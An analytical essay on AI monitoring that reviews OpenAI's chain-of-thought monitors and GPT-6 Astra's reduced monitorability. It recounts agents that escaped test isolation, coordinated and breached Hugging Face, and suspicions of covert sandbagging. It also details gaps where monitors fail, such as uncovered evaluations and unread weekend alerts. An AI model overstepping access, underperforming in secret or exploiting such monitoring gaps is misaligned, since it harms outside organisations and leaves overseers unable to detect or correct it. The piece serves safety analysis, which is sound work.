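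The missed cases also raise the question of how OpenAI defines severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to connect to computing jobs that belonged to other employees, and failed. In another, it issued a command to end every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Both attempts look minor if judged by their outcome. Koopman's indicators for self-driving vehicles count near misses as well as collisions, and there is reason to do the same here, because the command might not time out next time.

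The uneventful weeks after access resumed are encouraging, but OpenAI could only count the circumventions it detected. It was also adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, and says it did so without weakening them. It could check this by replaying the same incidents after each adjustment and comparing recall.

### What a chain of thought can show

A monitor can detect many severe actions from an agent's commands alone. It needs the chain of thought mainly to judge intentions. For example, if an agent performs badly on a research task, its actions may not show whether it made an honest mistake or deliberately did poor work (*sandbagging*).

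*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025), OpenAI's study of how to test this kind of monitoring, acknowledges that the chain of thought is not a complete record of how a model reaches its answer. Monitoring doesn't require a complete record. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately describes the model's reasoning, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to tell whether the model is doing something wrong. If an agent writes "I'll use the other team's password", a monitor can detect the problem even if the agent leaves out other reasons for its choice.

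A model's written reasoning may provide useful evidence on difficult tasks, because the model may be unable to solve them without writing down intermediate steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, found that models with swapped reasoning lost their accuracy only once the problems became large. This is consistent with models needing their written reasoning for larger problems, and it suggests that the reasoning on an easy task may reveal little about how the model solved it.

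### The accidental grading of chains of thought

Developers can make a model's chain of thought less reliable as evidence during training. If they penalise the model for what it writes there, it may learn to write more acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this happened when researchers penalised bad reasoning.

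In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally been given access to chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. It found the error by scanning past training runs with an automated detector it had built. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's analysis and notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

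OpenAI concluded that the error had probably not done substantial damage, mainly because access to the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on the rewards and the models' scores on monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

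Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that OpenAI consulted before publication, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure had raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements that the tests might not measure.

In Redwood's example, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the training attempts scored by the affected grader, and the grader lowers the reward only in those attempts. That grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty affects 15 attempts in a million. The review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of a multiplication error. The model could learn to stop mentioning such aims without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

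Even fifteen in a million is a large amount of a leading model's training. The reviewer guesses that this training might involve ten trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, so the affected part would contain about 150 million. In OpenAI's experiments, several properties of the chain of thought did not change with larger numbers of graded samples. The reviewer found this convincing for those properties but wanted similar experiments on rare mentions of misaligned aims.

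Even in this example, the monitor would probably still catch damaging actions, because the model would still have to plan them in its chain of thought. OpenAI would mainly lose early evidence that the model had dangerous aims. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such evidence.

The outside review also led OpenAI to add information to its post that answered the reviewer's most important questions. But OpenAI didn't reveal how much training it had done, which is commercially sensitive but needed to judge the risk. The reviewer says the post would not convince someone who assumed that OpenAI had reported its evidence selectively.

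### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's tests give a monitor the reasoning, the actions or both, and compare the monitor's answers with known labels. The score combines recall with the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves unflagged.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrows when Astra reasons at greater length. Monitors that read only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that read everything, as OpenAI's own system does, generally did worse. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes did not trigger the alert that pages the security team.

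Astra can also follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, for example by using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Reasoning that a model can shape at will is less reliable evidence for monitoring, though these results don't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use. OpenAI has not established the cause of Astra's higher success rate, but is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade the model's chain of thought.

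The monitorability tests also have weaknesses. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a critique on LessWrong, recreated OpenAI's "impossible" programming tasks, which a model should only be able to pass by cheating. One task required a solution of at most 96 characters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a valid one with 93. Counting that solution as cheating would penalise a monitor for correctly finding nothing wrong. The critique also argues that only some of OpenAI's tests measure whether a monitor can detect harmful actions. These problems make the exact scores less reliable, but they don't explain why Astra did worse than Sol on so many tests.

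OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its alignment tests suggested that Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol does. OpenAI describes alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from the monitor, including the fall from 73 to 34 serious flags in the simulated Codex tasks. If the monitor catches a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, that could explain part of the fall. To explain all of it, the share caught for Astra would have to be less than half the share caught for Sol. Astra therefore probably did improve, but by an unknown amount.

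Evaluation awareness adds to the uncertainty. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer severity 3 flags. This is evidence that the improvement is real, but the exclusion misses any tasks where Astra was aware of being evaluated and didn't write it down.

The news site Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that Astra deliberately does poor work on safety tasks it dislikes. It also quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Neither statement proves that Astra does this. If it did, it would also undermine the tests OpenAI uses to measure monitorability.

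Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that rewards chains of thought for preserving information about the model's output, without specifying which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor should look for. The method improved monitors' predictions on three safety benchmarks. OpenAI is also investigating training methods, along with monitors that read a model's internal activity. It has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but has not said what the limit is.

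## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had no plans to release this model, so it didn't have to assess the model's safety for a release decision. The monitors OpenAI had built for its own staff's agents weren't running on the tests either.

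OpenAI published its main account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August with a longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, appeared the same day.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 agents instead exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

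METR's investigators couldn't query the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also examined only about a week of activity in July, so most public information about the earlier signs comes from OpenAI.

### Signs and responses

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, one agent leaves the first unsanctioned message for others | No known response |
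| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | In late May, a team notices agents' messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to a shared internal service | No known response |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and resume their messages | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service and restarts its cybersecurity tests |
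| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | No known response at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Agents are active in OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |

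OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion came in late May, about six weeks beforehand, when an internal team saw both the messages and the internet access. But OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They therefore treated the outage as a security problem in one service, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

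In May, OpenAI lacked an effective escalation threshold. People had already seen the problem, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped. OpenAI could have required every run on the affected service to stop after any forbidden internet access until someone had explained the access. A false alarm under that rule might delay research by a day.

The case also shows why responders need to look beyond the fault they were called in to fix. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test run, another internal model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator credentials. If responders clean up only after the agents known to have caused an outage, they can leave such material for later agents to use.

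Hugging Face reported the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own systems raised an alarm on 19 July. The alarm came from ordinary security monitoring, which detected unusual use of credentials, not from a monitor that checks what agents write. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

### The gap in coverage

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which it had described in March, covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents. They did not cover the evaluations in which the intrusion took place, so they could not have flagged it, whatever their recall.

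A high overall coverage figure can hide such a gap. Suppose cybersecurity tests make up 2% of agents' activity at a company but produce half of the serious misbehaviour, because they ask models to attack software. If the company monitors everything except these tests, it has 98% coverage but misses half of the serious cases.

The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, such as classifiers, standing instructions and an automatic reviewer of the agent's actions. There is good reason to remove some of these, because OpenAI needs to know before release how well a model could attack software, and it learns little about that if the model refuses to attack the test software.

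OpenAI later found that the safeguards missing here, the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. If each of 1,200 unprotected agents had a 1% chance of doing so, about 12 would. Reducing that chance by a factor of 100 lowers the expected number to 0.12. There is still an 11% chance that at least one agent does it, and one may be enough when agents share what they find.

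The reason for removing refusals doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only reads an agent's work leaves the test result unchanged unless the model detects it and behaves differently. Computing overhead is a better argument against monitoring everything. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20%.

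If OpenAI had been able to monitor only some of the tests, it could have used its own records to choose where to start. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Time spent on an unsolved task would have been a useful early warning sign, because agents that run out of legitimate approaches are more likely to try forbidden ones.

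Most of the agents already had the hidden answer but believed the scoring also checked how they had found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to want to understand the scoring more than to steal answers. A monitor that looked only for stolen answers might have missed the main motive.

### Replaying the incident through new monitors

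OpenAI described its expanded monitoring on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the post, describes the system as working in stages. Classifiers that use little compute first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A language model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can examine the full history of cases that still look suspicious. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the agent's record with network logs to determine whether to alert a person.

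The first stage is the least proven, since OpenAI is still studying whether the classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the second stage. If the classifiers miss 40 serious cases a week, that sample has an 87% chance of including at least one, though the second stage must still detect it.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July records through it. According to Business Today, the monitors in the replay alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had claimed that the monitors it was then using gave a lead of more than a day. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

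The figure of "more than 30 hours" is hard to match with OpenAI's earlier account, in which the agents regained internet access on 8 July and ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, at least two days later. The figure is compatible with a gap that long, but OpenAI may have counted from a later escape or to an earlier step in the attack, such as the agents' use of exposed Hugging Face credentials.

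### How much hindsight weakens the replay

In August, OpenAI wrote that it had used the findings of its investigation to improve the monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitors in the October replay are newer, so they presumably include those improvements. If so, OpenAI was testing them on the same events it had used to improve them, and the results may overstate how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour.

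This affects the 30 minutes more than the 30 hours. Suppose the agents produced 200 suspicious sequences of actions, spread evenly over the 30 hours before the breach. A tuned monitor that catches 90% of them would raise an alert almost immediately. A much weaker monitor that catches 2% of them, independently of one another, would take about seven and a half hours on average to raise its first alert, and would have about a 2% chance of missing all 200. Even a large loss of recall would probably have left OpenAI most of a day to respond.

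The calculation fails if the misses have a common cause. A monitor whose instructions never mention messages between agents might overlook all 200 sequences for that reason. Shared misses are more likely in ExploitGym because every agent is attacking something by design, and the monitor must distinguish the assigned target from someone else's servers. But some agents stated the problem in their own reasoning. One wrote that its action was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part, so a monitor would have had reason to be suspicious at the time.

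OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its products on some of the July records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This evidence may depend less on hindsight because OpenAI had built the reviewer for ordinary use, though it did not say whether it had changed the reviewer since the incident. A better test would run the monitors exactly as they were in early July and compare the time of their first alert with that of the tuned version. The difference would show how much of the 30-hour lead came from hindsight.

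Tuning also affects comparisons between monitors built on different models. Diario TI reports that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, but that OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. It adds that OpenAI gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the advantage was.

The replay covers only detection. In late May, the agents continued after people saw the problem, so an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all monitored work. Only alerts from its most advanced training can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people during working hours, and paging for internal coding agents is switched off.

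For evaluations, this limit could cancel out the 30-hour lead. The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday and staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, it goes unread for 63 hours, more than twice the lead. An alert earlier on Friday would have reached someone in time. Whether the new system would have prevented the intrusion therefore depends partly on what time the alert would have arrived.

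The replay also uses records from agents that METR found rarely seemed to be trying to avoid human detection. Catching them is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch agents that know about it and hide their intentions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in a three-week pilot review of the system as of 21 July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of them.

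### The September event

On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged the event within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to notice that the agents had regained internet access.

This is stronger evidence than the replay because OpenAI couldn't have tuned the monitors to an event that hadn't happened yet. It was still a favourable case. The model was breaking out of isolation, as the July agents had done, so OpenAI had prepared for that kind of behaviour. It also happened in a training run, where alerts can reach staff at any hour. It was a Sunday, so the same alert from an evaluation might have waited until Monday.

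One success is also weak evidence about the monitor's recall. A monitor with 5% recall would pass a single fair trial one time in 20, and September wasn't a fair trial, because the public heard about the event after the monitor caught it. If the monitor had missed three similar events, the record would look the same.

OpenAI responded much more decisively than in May. IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

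This was the second pause in three months. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A low false-alarm rate is valuable because if every false alarm stopped the company for 11 days, staff would soon be under pressure to raise the threshold.

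### The new commitments

Between August and November, OpenAI published rules and guidelines that together come closer to linking criteria to responses than its earlier promises did.

| What triggers it | What OpenAI has committed to or proposed | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitor the chain of thought in all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools | 26 August |
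| A model belongs to the Astra class | Also monitor every other use of the model with tools | 26 August |
| Staff can't show within 30 minutes of a page that a most severe alert is false | Pause the activity | 26 August |
| A frontier training run is due to continue | Require structured safety documentation first, ideally a safety case | 28 September |
| A research job uses a model as an agent | Link the job to an approved safety case | 9 November |
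| A monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet | Stop the work automatically | 18 November |

#### Monitoring tied to capability

The first two rules close the gap that mattered in July, when evaluations were among the kinds of work left out of monitoring. Coverage now depends on how capable the model is and whether it can use tools, rather than on the kind of work. The rule is stricter for Astra-class models because they may reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks.

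Capability is a sensible trigger for monitoring, but a developer often learns how capable a model is only by running the evaluations that the rule requires it to monitor. OpenAI described the model behind the intrusion as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rule would have covered it if OpenAI had judged it by size. A safer rule would require developers to monitor every new model until tests show it is below the threshold.

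The rule's threshold also applies to each model individually. OpenAI found that sharing discoveries and computing power made the agents far more capable than any of them would have been alone. A thousand agents based on a model just below the threshold might therefore be more dangerous than one agent based on a model just above it. OpenAI partly allows for this by monitoring more than the rule requires. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

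A version of the system also monitors customers' use of tools with models above the Critical threshold. It can pause a conversation, and business customers can receive alerts. OpenAI's human reviewers don't routinely see the cases, which protects customers' privacy but means the system relies more heavily on its automated stages.

#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has set two separate 30-minute limits. The Next Web describes the first, a target for raising an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The second starts when one of the most severe alerts pages a responder. If the responder cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the activity should pause.

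The new rule reverses the usual burden of proof by stopping the agents after a serious alert unless somebody shows that the alert is a mistake. In May, the agents continued because nobody had shown that they were dangerous. The rule's weak point is that an alert may go unread. Diario TI reports that in late October OpenAI was working on a safeguard to pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would also solve the problem of the Friday evening alert.

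OpenAI has built a faster way to stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that must authorise every request a research job makes to a model. When a person or monitor stops a job, Control Room refuses its further requests, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

If both 30-minute limits run out, agents have just over an hour between the first concerning action and the stop. If the July agents' 70,000 messages and files were spread evenly over six days, they exchanged nearly 500 an hour. An hour is therefore long enough for a large group to share a discovery, but most of what happened in July took much longer.

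The 35 seconds are the easiest part of the delay to measure but perhaps the least important, because a person or a monitor must first notice the problem and decide to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

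#### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each generation of models brings new abilities that make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Six weeks later, Control Room required an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent.

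The safety case requirement extends the idea of a release criterion to models that may never be released, such as the one that entered Hugging Face. Its effect depends on what a safety case must contain to be approved. It adds little if a researcher can get approval by writing that the environment is isolated, since OpenAI had believed that ExploitGym was isolated.

A useful safety case would specify what observation would prove it wrong. OpenAI comes close to this in its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, says that training now takes place without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The safety claim is that models in training are offline, and the indicator that it has failed is an internet connection.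 A single connection is enough to stop the work, without anyone having to read an alert. Of OpenAI's new rules, this one most resembles a safety performance indicator for a self-driving vehicle.

It works because isolation is easy to define, unlike most of the other behaviour that worries OpenAI. No single event proves that an agent has deceived its user or followed a bad instruction from another agent, so people or models must interpret what it did. The 30-minute rule remains the main protection in such cases.

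### What to do with flagged training runs

OpenAI found in its review that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common over a training run that contributed to the July model, and that training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in its cybersecurity tests.

Lowering the reward whenever the monitor flags an attempt to cheat could teach the model to hide its intentions, as happened when researchers penalised bad reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves flagged attempts in the training data with their rewards unchanged, according to Diario TI. In principle, training can then reward an attempt that the monitor has caught.

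OpenAI is instead changing the tasks and the grading. It is adding graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, and that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such rewards would have been relevant to the 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks, where an agent gained nothing by giving up. This approach also keeps the monitor separate from the reward, so the monitor's alerts remain better evidence than they would be if they affected the reward. But agents can also fool a grader that judges methods, and OpenAI has not yet shown that the new training prevents the behaviour seen in July.

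### How long companies took to notice and disclose

Other organisations besides Hugging Face were affected. Axios reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said its models had also breached real systems during evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the announcement to 30 July and the earliest misconfigured evaluations to April. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) covers OpenAI's disclosure of the September event.

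| Incident | Arose in | Began | Developer noticed | Developer told the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Evaluation | 11 July | 19 July, after 8 days | 21 July, after 10 days |
| OpenAI's model contacts an outside chatbot | Training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September, within 5 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | Evaluation | As early as April | By 30 July | 30 July, up to four months after the first breach |

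OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion two days after its alert, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. A legal duty to report within 15 days of discovering an incident, such as California's, would not have shortened the time before discovery. Anthropic's longer delay probably has a similar explanation. If it found the breaches by searching old records after OpenAI's announcement, as the order of events suggests, it could have run the same search months earlier. A developer could search its evaluation records for outside connections every week with little effort.

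All three incidents happened during training or testing, before a company usually decides whether a model is ready for release. The organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in the tests.

The table covers only a few of the known cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI announced six more incidents in September, along with a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. That process addresses the failure in late May more directly than any of the new monitors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases companies admitted after July.

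California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". That number depends on what counts as an incident. It may also rise as monitoring improves, even if the agents' behaviour stays the same, because OpenAI would detect more incidents.

Outside tests of the monitors could show how much of any change comes from detection. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
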